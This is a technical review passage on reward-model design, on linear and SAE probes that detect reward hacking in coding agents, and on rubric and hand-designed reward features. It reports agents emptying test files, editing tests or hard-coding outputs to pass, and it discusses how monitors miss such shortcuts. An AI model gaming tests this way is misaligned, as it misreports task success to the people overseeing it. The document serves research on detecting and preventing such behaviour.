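The proposed remedy groups similar scores and gives every response in a group the same reward. To decide which scores are similar, it runs the reward model repeatedly with some units randomly switched off and measures how much the score varies. On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, this reduced oversensitivity but also modestly reduced the model's ability to distinguish better responses from worse ones. In reinforcement learning on instruction-following and mathematics, the grouped rewards were never significantly worse than the original rewards and were often much better.

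Grouping can merge neighbouring scores but cannot reverse their order, so it could put Sock and Farah in the same group but never rank Farah above Sock. It also cannot correct an error that is large compared with the model's own variation, such as a large and consistent bonus for padding.

### Reward models with SAE features

Some researchers have given reward heads SAE features as input, chiefly to make the scores easier to explain. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains an SAE on activations from an intermediate layer of a language model, discards the layers above it and trains a new head on the feature values:

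r = v_1·z_1 + … + v_m·z_m + b

Each term is one feature's contribution to the reward, so a developer could find a feature for flattery and check whether its weight is positive. The SAE's selection step may compute some conjunctions, as it can for other linear classifiers. But discarding the upper layers removes any interactions those layers would have computed, and training the new head cannot restore them.

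Nadaf describes a way to keep the original reward model. If an SAE approximates the last activation as z_1·d_1 + … + z_m·d_m + g, feature i contributes z_i·(w·d_i) to the reward, and w·d_i can be calculated without further training or running the model. Nadaf had not yet run this analysis, which would not explain any part of the reward that comes from the SAE's reconstruction error.

*SAFER* (2025) uses an SAE to inspect a reward model. It runs preferred and rejected responses from a safety dataset through the model, encodes the activations as SAE features and keeps the features with the top rating for safety relevance. This can show which safety concepts the model represents, but a concept missing from the SAE's features may still be present in the activations.

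A feature that clearly separates high from low rewards can still have a misleading label. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B that had earned high or low rewards. A selected subset of its 16,384 features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means overlapping ones. However, the features largely detected whether the solution was finished rather than the quality of the reasoning. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the low-reward ones, and a classifier using only length, a completed reasoning block and a boxed answer reached an AUROC of 0.70. An SAE trained without the reward information did not separate the groups at all. If a reward head gave such features positive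 weights, a policy could raise its score by boxing an answer without improving the reasoning.

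## Probes that look for reward hacking in a model's activations

The detectors in the previous section examine the reward model. A developer can also check the policy's activations for signs of reward hacking while it works. Most of this research concerns coding agents, which write programs, run tests and revise their code. The tests serve as a proxy reward, and an agent can pass them without solving the problem, for example by deleting a failing test or hard-coding the expected outputs.

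Linear probes detect reward hacking well when their training labels mark the hacking itself. Their largest known failures come from the labels and training data, but nobody seems to have run the comparison that would show whether linear probes also miss interactions.

### Reward hacking as a conjunction

Reward hacking is plausibly an interaction, because neither of its two parts is suspicious alone. An agent is supposed to pass the tests, and it may honestly fail to solve a hard problem. In a reward hack, the code passes the tests without doing the task.

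Let P = 1 if the code passes the tests and F = 1 if it fails the real task, so that a hack is P AND F. P + F is 2 for a hack and 1 for an honest success or an honest failure. A linear probe that computes P + F and applies a threshold of 1.5 therefore separates hacks from the other two cases, provided the layer encodes both features. The layer may not encode F, because an agent doesn't always detect that its solution is wrong.

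Even if the layer encodes both whether a solution passed the tests (P) and whether it failed the task (F), a probe can learn only one of them when the other never varies in training. If a developer trains a probe only on solutions that passed the tests, P is constant and the label equals F, so the probe learns to detect failure at the task. If the developer uses only failed tasks, F is constant and the probe learns to detect whether the solution passed the tests.

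| Case | P | F | Trained on all cases | Trained on passing solutions only | Trained on failed tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 0 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Honest failure | 0 | 1 | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Hack | 1 | 1 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

These errors are not blind spots, since adding the missing cases to the training data would correct them.

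P and F do not fully define hacking, because an honest attempt with a bug can also pass weak tests. A stricter definition adds a third feature, A, for whether the agent took a shortcut. A linear probe can still detect the conjunction of all three with a threshold of 2.5 on A + P + F, but the developer has to decide whether the monitor should look for the conjunction or for A alone.

### Attempted and successful shortcuts

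Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs for *HACKTRACE*, in which the language model Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. The model could edit the tests in some runs but only its solution in others. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files of most runs contained a shortcut. One label marks every attempted shortcut, and a second marks only successful exploits, in which the model took a shortcut, passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

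Jiang and colleagues' simplest monitor adds up the standardised scores of 88 logistic regressions fitted to average and final-token activations from 22 layers, so it is a linear readout of those activations. Another, MultiMax, computes a weighted sum for each token and averages the eight highest. The table shows AUROC on new problems where the agent could edit the tests. They calculated AUROC within each problem and then averaged across problems, so a probe could not score well just by recognising which problems invite cheating.

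| Probe | Training label | AUROC for attempts | AUROC for successful exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Attempts | 0.962 | 0.752 |
| Linear | Successful exploits | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| MultiMax | Attempts | 0.981 | 0.721 |
| MultiMax | Successful exploits | 0.650 | 0.968 |

A linear probe trained to detect successful exploits does so almost perfectly, although the test set has only 333 of them, 80% on three problems. The same probe usually ranks attempted shortcuts below honest runs. Most of the 2,478 attempts failed, and the probe's training labels count every failed attempt as a negative example.

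The simple conjunction does not fully explain this reversal. If the activations encoded A and P as two clean features, the probe would give both a positive weight, and a failed shortcut would outscore an honest failure. Jiang and colleagues checked this with a smaller linear probe trained only on runs with editable tests. It separated shortcuts from honest work with an AUROC of 0.851 among runs that passed the visible tests, but only 0.471, slightly below chance, among runs that failed them. The probe must have used other features that distinguish successful shortcuts from failed ones. Such features are plausible because in about three in ten attempts with editable tests, the agent emptied or gutted the test file and wrote no solution.

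When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on labels for attempts, using the same number of positive examples from the same problems, its AUROC among failing runs rose to 0.940. The activations therefore contained the information in a form that a linear probe could use, and the earlier probe performed poorly because of its labels.

Narrow training data caused a similar failure. When the agent could edit the tests, nearly all its shortcuts involved editing them. Probes trained only on these runs often missed hard-coded answers in runs with read-only tests. On the read-only runs, a last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.592 and an attention probe 0.671, although MultiMax reached 0.959. Adding examples of hard-coding to the training data raised the AUROC of every probe design to at least 0.995.

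The probes were more robust to a change of prompt. The original prompts included an instruction to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and the read-only version openly allowed hard-coding. Removing this language from the read-only prompt cut shortcuts from 22% of runs to 0.9%. At a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate on the original test data, the linear probe detected 78% of the 37 remaining shortcuts and flagged 0.2% of honest runs.

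A classifier that did not use activations was about as accurate. Over both kinds of run, a logistic regression on 22 simple features of the finished files had an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.974 for the linear probe and 0.987 for MultiMax. The main practical advantage of an activation probe here is that it can produce a score before the agent has finished writing.

### When the label marks the model

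Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, varied how much reward hacking a model had learned. They fine-tuned Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by training adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They trained a control adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and a hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit a stated scoring rule. They trained four more adapters on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples.

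The monitor reads the last four layers. At each layer:

1. An SAE rewrites each token's activation as 8,000 features.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the standardised features into the directions in which they vary most.
3. Logistic regression turns the result into a probability of hacking.

The monitor averages the probabilities over tokens and layers and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5. Wilhelm and colleagues trained it only on the control and hack adapters, so the tests on the mixtures used models that were not in its training data. The table gives its F1 score, with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer as the correct label.

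| Share of hacking examples | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The training labels behind these good scores record which adapter produced each text, not whether it contains reward hacking, so an honest answer from the hack adapter counts as a positive example. The monitor could therefore learn any consistent difference between the two adapters, such as their writing style. Its average output would still rise with the share of hacking examples, as it broadly did.

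GPT-4o's judgements do test behaviour, but the F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks. A monitor that flags every answer has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of hacks, so it would score 0.907 if 83% of answers were hacks and 0.760 if 61% were. The perfect scores on the control adapter are also puzzling, because the usual F1 is undefined when there are no hacks and the monitor flags none. A clearer test would measure AUROC within one mixed adapter, where every answer comes from the same weights and only the behaviour differs.

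Wilhelm and colleagues did not report a baseline that uses raw activations, so we can't tell whether the SAE helped. In the broader comparisons described earlier, ordinary probes generally did as well as probes that use an SAE. The ablation in Wilhelm's paper compares 2, 64 and 256 PCA components, and more components usually worked better. PCA may remove an interaction that the SAE has captured, if that interaction varies as little as the XOR directions that Marks found.

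### A single direction for hacking

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) labelled individual sentences instead of whole models. They used 103 long runs by Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The agent hacked the tests in 42 runs. Another language model, GLM-5, identified segments, each about a sentence long, in which the agent was hacking and others in which it declined to.

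From 24 of these runs, Meek and colleagues built a difference-in-means probe in two stages. They first calculated how the average hacking segment differs from the rest of its run, which gives a direction v_h, and did the same for declining segments to get v_d. After scaling both to length 1, they subtracted one from the other:

u = (v_h − v_d) / ‖v_h − v_d‖

The subtraction matters because agents tend to hack or decline at the end of their reasoning, just before they act. The hacking and declining directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, and the shared part seems to represent being about to act. A probe that contrasted hacking with all other text could have flagged an agent as hacking when it was only about to act.

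The averages of hacking and declining segments differ along u, so by the class-average theorem this behaviour is not hidden from linear readouts on this data. The paper shows detection AUROC only in plots, which makes it harder to estimate how many hacks the probe would miss. Meek and colleagues mainly used u to change the agent's behaviour. When they stopped activations from going beyond a set point along u, hacking fell from 27% to 3% of 60 runs. The agent's success rate on solvable versions of the tasks was 77%, compared with 75% before.

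ImpossibleBench also has the constant-feature problem, because every run that passes the tests is a hack. A probe could therefore learn to recognise an agent that expects to pass rather than one that is hacking. Two findings are evidence against this. The words most strongly associated with the hacking end of u include "trick" and "disguised", while the other end includes Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct". Steering away from u also left the agent able to solve ordinary problems. The probe's false alarm rate on honest solutions that pass would be more direct evidence.

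The tests in other domains also measured steering rather than detection. On 309 non-coding prompts from School of Reward Hacks, steering away from u reduced hacking from 42% to 28%. Activations were distributed differently on these prompts, so the researchers had to choose a new steering strength using 91 other prompts from the same dataset. An alarm threshold set on code would probably need similar adjustment. When the model wrote stories about characters with a reason to lie, strong steering towards u increased lying in five of six stories. In one of them, the share of versions in which the character lied rose from 45% to 90%.

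Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, provide better evidence that detection itself can transfer. They took 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, such as one about closing support tickets without fixing anything and one about resolving the problem properly. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences in each pair to get a "shortcut" direction, then applied it to two small models during reinforcement learning on coding problems where the models could rewrite the tests. The shortcut direction separated hacking runs from other runs with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

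Wu and Tang also extracted directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. They found that both tracked hacking less closely than the shortcut direction did, and they did not test a combined score. One direction may have been enough because rewriting the tests was itself the hack, so the probe only had to detect that action and did not need to combine it with whether the solution worked.

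How a monitor combines information across tokens may matter more than whether it processes each token nonlinearly. Meek and colleagues found that the highest projection onto u shortly before an action predicted a hack better than the average projection did. MultiMax, which also picks out peaks, performed best among the single activation probes that Jiang and colleagues tested without rerunning the model. Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor averages over all the reasoning, even though its hacking signal in Qwen rose mainly towards the end.

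### Separate probes for the parts of a hack

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tried to measure the components of reward hacking separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against incomplete tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one solves the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there is a specific way it could pass the tests without solving the task. Two other language models rated each answer from 0 to 5.

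Each question had its own difference-in-means probe, computed from the model's activations just before it answered. The probe was the average activation for answers rated 4 or 5 minus the average for those rated 0 or 1. On held-out examples, the probes had AUROCs of 0.86 for correctness, 0.90 for the predicted test result and 0.85 for exploit reasoning. On loopholes left out of the fitting data, the AUROCs were 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81, respectively.

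The ratings measure how clearly the model assesses a solution, not what it concludes. A well-argued answer can earn a 5 whether the model judges the solution correct or wrong. So although these probes look like detectors for the parts of the conjunction, the correctness probe is not a probe for F, and adding its score to the test-result probe's score would not give P + F.

Beigi and colleagues forecast hacking from the share of known hacks for which all three answers are rated at least 4, though they calculate this from the rated answers and not from activations. The share reached 0.35 around training step 124, and sustained hacking, at a rate of 25%, began around step 164. The share also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Among checkpoints where the model hacked less than 5% of the time, those with a low share had a hack rate of 5% twenty steps later,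 compared with 37% for those with a high share.

The paper does not compare the combination's forecasts with those of its components, so it is unknown whether the combination predicts hacking better than its best component. Exploit reasoning could account for most of the result. It emerged last, around step 103, compared with steps 27 and 47 for the other two, and the combined score can never exceed the share of hacks with a high exploit-reasoning rating. However, the correctness and exploit-reasoning ratings had a correlation of only 0.28, so requiring both may improve the forecast. Comparing forecasts of later hacking based on each rating alone, a weighted sum of all three, and their conjunction would answer the question.

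The combined score also measures what the model can work out about its tests, which is different from whether it is cheating. When the researchers switched to a reward based on complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. The persistent score is a useful warning, since hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps of restoring the faulty tests. But a monitor that relied on this score to catch current hacking would raise many false alarms.

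### A test that would expose a missed interaction

The studies differ in what their labels mean, what they compare the probe with and how far they move from the training data.

| Study | What a positive label marks | Main comparisons for the probe | Main shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Text from the hack adapter | Different numbers of PCA components | Adapters trained on mixtures |
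| Meek and colleagues | A sentence judged to be hacking | Average and maximum projection | Non-coding tasks, for steering only |
| Beigi and colleagues | A clear answer to one of three questions | Shuffled labels and a coding-success direction | Other checkpoints and new loopholes |
| Jiang and colleagues | A shortcut in the final files | Text features, added questions and other ways of combining tokens | New problems, prompts and kinds of shortcut |

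None of them compares a linear probe with an MLP or polynomial probe on the same activations.

The labels that Jiang and colleagues collected would support such a comparison. Runs can be sorted into four groups: shortcuts that pass, shortcuts that fail, honest work that passes and honest work that fails. A developer could train a linear probe and an MLP probe on the same activations from all four groups, and measure how well each probe separates shortcuts from honest work, first among passing runs and then among failing runs. Suppose the linear probe did well on one of these sets and badly on the other, even with more data of the same kind, while the MLP probe did well on both. The linear probe's form would then be the likely cause of its poor performance.

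Jiang and colleagues report part of this breakdown for their linear probe. Among runs that passed the visible tests, the probe's AUROC was 0.997 when the tests were read-only and 0.953 when they were editable, close to its results on all runs. These results give little sign that the probe misses an interaction, although the 0.953 comes from only 17 problems and has a 95% interval of 0.892 to 0.997.

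A harder evaluation of these probes would include tasks where the same action is reward hacking in one case and correct in another. Editing a test is a shortcut if the user asked for working code, but it is the assignment if the user asked for a faulty test to be corrected. A monitor that flags only unrequested edits has to detect the conjunction of an edit and no request for one. A monitor that must also flag an agent for leaving the faulty test alone has to detect the XOR of request and edit, which a linear probe can read only if the network has already computed it.

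## Hand-designed feature sets: what they repair and what they leave out

When a network has not computed the combination a monitor needs, a designer who knows which combination matters can compute it separately and add it to the linear readout's inputs. Reinforcement learning researchers used hand-designed features long before language models, and these are easier to study than a network's activations because the designer knows exactly what each feature means. Some rewards for language models now use them too, with features such as accuracy or politeness. Hand-designed features can completely repair a missing interaction, but they don't help with qualities the designer left out.

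### Polynomial, Fourier and tile features

A reinforcement learning agent estimates how much future reward to expect from each state. A linear estimate takes little compute, and some training methods guarantee that it converges. But the state is often given as a few raw numbers, such as a pole's angle and angular velocity, and a weighted sum of those numbers can't represent interactions between them. Three standard feature sets let a linear estimate represent these interactions.

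Polynomial features are products of powers of the k state numbers:

s1^c1 · s2^c2 · … · sk^ck

In an order-n basis, each exponent can be any whole number from 0 to n. With two state numbers and n = 1, the features are 1, s1, s2 and s1·s2. A state of k numbers gives (n + 1)^k features, because each of the k exponents independently takes one of n + 1 values. For a state of 12 numbers, that is 4,096 features at order 1 and 531,441 at order 2. A complete polynomial of degree 2 in 12 variables has only 91 coefficients, because degree limits the sum of the exponents while order limits each one separately.

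Fourier features are waves. The designer rescales each state number to lie between 0 and 1 and uses

cos(π(c1·s1 + c2·s2 + … + ck·sk))

where each c is again a whole number from 0 to n, so the basis also has (n + 1)^k features. If only one c is above zero, the wave varies along one dimension. If two are, it represents an interaction. For example, cos(π(s1 + s2)) equals 1 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and −1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so this single feature computes XOR. Fourier features handle sudden jumps in value badly, because each wave extends over the whole state space.

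Tile coding divides the state space into a grid and gives each cell a feature that is 1 when the state falls inside it and 0 otherwise. Designers usually lay several offset grids over the same space, so that nearby states share most of their active cells and the agent can apply what it learns in one state to others close by. A cell such as "angle between 5 and 10 degrees, velocity between 0 and 5" is a conjunction, so it can have a different weight from a cell with the same velocity but another angle. With ten intervals per dimension, one grid over 12 dimensions would have a trillion cells.

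All three sets therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Beyond about five, someone has to decide which combinations to include.

### Adding conjunctions where errors persist

The agent can also choose which features to combine. In *Online Discovery of Feature Dependencies* (Geramifard, Doshi and colleagues, 2011), it starts with yes-or-no features for things such as a drone's location or fuel level, and adds conjunctions of them where its predictions stay wrong.

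1. After each action, the agent computes its prediction error, δ = r + γQ_next − Q. Here Q is the value it predicted for the current state and action, r is the reward it received, Q_next is its prediction for the next state and action, and γ discounts later rewards.
2. For every pair of features active at that moment, it adds the size of the error, |δ|, to a running total for the pair.
3. When a pair's total passes a threshold, their conjunction becomes a new feature. Its weight starts as the sum of the two features' weights, so the predictions do not change at first.
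4. From then on, the conjunction replaces the two features in the sum whenever both are present.

The agent now has one weight for *a* alone, one for *b* alone and one for both together. Weights of 1, 1 and 0 give XOR. A conjunction can later combine with another feature, so the agent can build groups of three or more.

Geramifard and colleagues prove that, if the agent follows a fixed policy that keeps returning to every state, the method either removes the prediction error entirely or eventually adds every possible conjunction. Given enough time, it does as well as any nonlinear function of the same starting features. Because it looks for persistent errors rather than differences between class averages, it would also find a balanced XOR, which the usual way of selecting SAE features would miss.

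The running total of errors favours common pairs. An error of 0.1 on each of 1,000 visits adds 100 to the total, while a single error of 5 adds only 5, so the agent may take a long time to add a conjunction for a rare but serious interaction. Random rewards also produce errors that no feature can remove, and the agent may respond by adding useless conjunctions.

Two of the four test problems involved teams of drones. In the surveillance task, three drones watched two targets. The team earned 20 points for every time step in which one drone observed a target while another relayed the report, and lost 50 for each drone that ran out of fuel away from the refuelling area. The state had 12 numbers, which gave the fuel, location, motor condition and camera condition of each drone. In the rescue task, a medical drone could save injured people only if a communications drone was close enough to relay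 its messages.

In the surveillance task with three drones, low fuel was harmless at the refuelling area and dangerous elsewhere, so a linear estimate using only the starting features misjudged the danger. The new method found features that combined fuel with location, and after about 20,000 steps it was sending the drones out to work. An agent that stored a separate value for every state and action kept all three drones in maintenance even after 100,000 steps, because nothing it learned in one state carried over to another. The new method ended with roughly 17,700 features for a task with about 147 million combinations of state and action.

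To check whether the choice of conjunctions mattered, Geramifard and colleagues also added conjunctions at random and at the same rate.

| Task | Score | Random conjunctions | Conjunctions chosen by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Steps balanced, up to 3,000 | 2,953 | 3,000 |
| Stacking blocks | Total reward, at most about 1 | −0.80 | −0.24 |
| Surveillance | Total reward | 174 | 280 |
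| Rescue | Total reward | 10 | 12 |

The 95% confidence intervals did not overlap on any task. However, the method cannot repair a poor starting list. If the list omits the agent's location, for example, no conjunction of the other features will supply it.

### Relative positions in Atari games

Atari games are a harder test because the input is a screen of pixels. In 2015 the leading system was the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned its own features. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) tried to match its performance with a linear estimate on fixed features.

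The starting feature set divides the screen into a 16 by 14 grid of tiles and records which of 128 colours appear in each tile, which gives 28,672 yes-or-no features. Three additions followed in turn.

| Addition | Example | Possible features in the resulting set | Games improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions | Yellow three tiles below red, anywhere on the screen | 6.9 million | 41 of 53, against four earlier linear feature sets |
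| Motion | Yellow now, three tiles below where red was five frames ago | 20.6 million | 40 of 49 |
| Objects | The same pairs, with connected patches of colour in place of single pixels | 114.7 million | 29 of 49, against both sets above |

One of the four earlier sets already included pairs of colours, but only at fixed positions. An agent using it had to learn separately, for each part of the screen, what it means for a ball to be just left of a paddle. The first addition recorded only whether the same pairs occurred anywhere on the screen. Its large gain therefore came from sharing what the agent learned about a pair across positions, rather than from including pairs. In Pong, earlier linear agents rarely scored more than a few points, and the new one won by an average of 20 to 15. With motion features and much longer training, the new agent rarely let its opponent score.

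Object features nearly doubled the average score in Q\*bert, from 3,609 to 6,947, but halved it in Asterix, from 8,929 to 4,401. Liang and colleagues suspect that the method merged separate objects in Asterix, which would mean that a designer's assumption about what counts as an object can remove information the agent needs.

The final agent was competitive with DQN, though probably slightly worse. Liang and colleagues trained it 24 times on each game, and its median score beat DQN's in 21 of 49 games. The comparison is rough because DQN's developers reported only one training run per game and used the best version of the network from that run. DQN did better in games such as Breakout and Space Invaders, which require a view of the whole screen. Liang and colleagues note that pairs of features do not easily capture such a view.

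### Scoring named attributes

For language models, a designer can describe a feature in words and ask another model to score it. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) chose 13 attributes, including factuality, readability and whether a reply gives enough detail. They had a language model score each reply from 1 to 10 on every attribute, added the reply's length as a fourteenth feature, and fitted logistic regression to people's preferences. A linear reward head on frozen activations is fitted the same way, but with thousands of features instead of 14.

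Go and colleagues tested for over-optimisation using Gao and colleagues' method. They used an existing reward model as the gold model and applied best-of-n sampling against each proxy. The table gives the rank correlation between the average proxy and gold scores as n grew, where 1 means the two always rose together. In a separate test, Claude 2 compared the best of 16 replies with a randomly chosen one. Each cell gives results for two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP.

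| Reward model | Rank correlation with gold score | Win rate against a random reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 / 0.981 | 81.0% / 67.2% |
| Attributes scored by Flan-T5 | 0.926 / 0.928 | 74.2% / 58.0% |
| Standard reward model built on Flan-T5 | 0.665 / 0.057 | 58.8% / 56.4% |

The fair comparison is between the two Flan-T5 rows, because both use the same 3-billion-parameter network and preference data. The GPT-3.5 correlations look better than they should, because cost limited that model to n = 16 while the others went up to n = 256, where over-optimisation is more likely.

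Splitting quality into attributes seems to explain little of the improvement. On HH-RLHF, a Flan-T5 model that scored only "helpfulness" won 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 74.2% for all 14 features, with standard errors of about three points. Most of the advantage over the standard reward model apparently came from asking a language model for a judgement. Go and colleagues suggest that they had too little preference data to train the standard model well.

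The attributes can contain interactions that the final sum cannot express. Whether a reply is "too long" depends on the question, and the language model scores this attribute with access to both, so the score resembles the feature missing from the earlier length example. In the GPT-3.5 version, however, this attribute had a weight of only 0.016, compared with 0.101 for length itself, and extra length still raised the sum on every question.

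### Multiplying rules before the linear fit

OpenAI's rule-based rewards compute some interactions explicitly. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break a safety policy into simple propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each is true. The reward is then

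R = R_rm + w_1·φ_1 + … + w_N·φ_N

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, and the φ's are the rule-based features.

Some of these features are the proposition probabilities themselves. Others are the probabilities that the response belongs to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". To calculate these class probabilities, Mu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescale the results across classes. They do this before taking the weighted sum, so the linear fit receives conjunctions as inputs. Suppose an ideal refusal only had to refuse without criticising the user. A response that refuses with probability 0.95 and criticises with probability 0.9 would get 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.10, for "ideal" before rescaling. A response with the same probability of refusing but only a 0.05 probability of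 criticising would get about 0.90. A weighted sum of the two propositions would give both responses equal credit for refusing, however likely each was to criticise the user.

The classes also depend on the request. The ideal response refuses a harmful request and complies with a harmless one, so the "ideal" feature resolves the XOR of harm and refusal before the linear fit. This requires the request to be classified correctly. Automatic labels agreed with human labels on 85% to 96% of training requests, depending on the type of response required.

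Human evaluators checked two failures, producing disallowed content and refusing harmless requests.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance, although the model trained only for helpfulness was already close. The ablations remove other parts of the method but keep the class features, so the contribution of the products is unknown.

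### Letting the prompt set the weights

ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 heads and a gate, adds a different kind of interaction, between the prompt and the attribute scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, froze an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B and fitted a linear layer to predict ratings for attributes such as correctness, safety and verbosity. They then trained the gate, a small MLP that takes the prompt's last activation as input and outputs a weight for each attribute. The gate can therefore give safety a large weight when a prompt invites harm and almost none when it poses a mathematics problem.

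The gate's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the gate cannot directly reverse an attribute's effect. To favour long answers on some questions and short ones on others, it would have to shift weight between an attribute that rewards detail and one that rewards brevity. For any one prompt, the reward is still a weighted sum of attributes, so it cannot represent, for example, that clear writing matters only if the answer is correct, unless one of the attributes already captures this.

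Most attribute ratings also rose with verbosity. Wang and colleagues corrected each one by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity rating:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i·r_verbose

They chose λ_i so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity over a reference dataset. This removes the correlation only on average, so an attribute's rating could still rise with padding on one kind of prompt and fall with useful detail on another, with the two effects cancelling.

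ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench and 76.8 on its Chat-Hard part, compared with 83.6 and 65.1 for the reward model it was built from. These gains are larger than those from the nonlinear heads described earlier, but ArmoRM also learned from additional rating and preference data. We can't tell how much the gate contributed without a version that has fixed weights and the same training. A later gated model, *PrefMoE* (2026), learns its experts from the data, so its components have no names for a developer to check.

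### Rubrics and the return of the weighted sum

By 2026 many researchers were using rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A language model, the grader, checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Rubrics allow far more specific features than a fixed list of attributes, but the reward is still usually a weighted sum.

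*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how summed rewards affect medical advice. When a reward adds up scores on separate criteria, a correct decision about whether someone needs emergency care may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. The paper trained Qwen3-4B against such rewards and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-written criteria for whether the response gets the important decision right.

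| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The patch example showed the same fault for AND, where a linear reward gave credit for editing the right file even when the code was wrong.

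The remedy divides the rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it:

group score = q_1 · q_2 · … · q_m

where each q is 1 if the response satisfies that criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose a group contains the emergency decision and the water reminder, each with a weight of 1, and the model gets the decision right 20% of the time. Under a sum, always adding the reminder raises the expected reward by 1. Under the product, it raises the reward by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Once the reminder is always there, raising the success rate on the decision from 20% to 100% is worth 0.8 under the sum and 1.6 under the product.

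Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone was not the cause. Asking the grader for one overall score on the whole checklist recovered nearly 40%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding up separate criteria, but weaker evidence that strict conjunctions are the right replacement. The full method, which also rewrites the groups and adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, still left the model's appropriateness well below its starting level. The problem did not appear in writing and dialogue, where judges who saw no rubric preferred the model trained on the weighted sum to the untrained one.

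Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, find two other faults, one in the grader and one in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) and had three leading models recheck the results. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as met were rejected by all three models. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

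The most common grading error, 33% of more than 53,000 cases, was accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Even when a designer writes both requirements into the criterion, the grader may not enforce both. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the other, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

Even with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model only when they used the rubric; without it, they preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to qualities the rubric left out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the rubric scores were summed. The two explanations are compatible, since changing the sum recovered only part of the loss.

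### When an attribute is missing from the list

The strongest theoretical objection to hand-designed rewards concerns what they leave out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who gives an AI system a reward that depends on only some of the attributes the person cares about. All the attributes compete for limited resources. If optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes.

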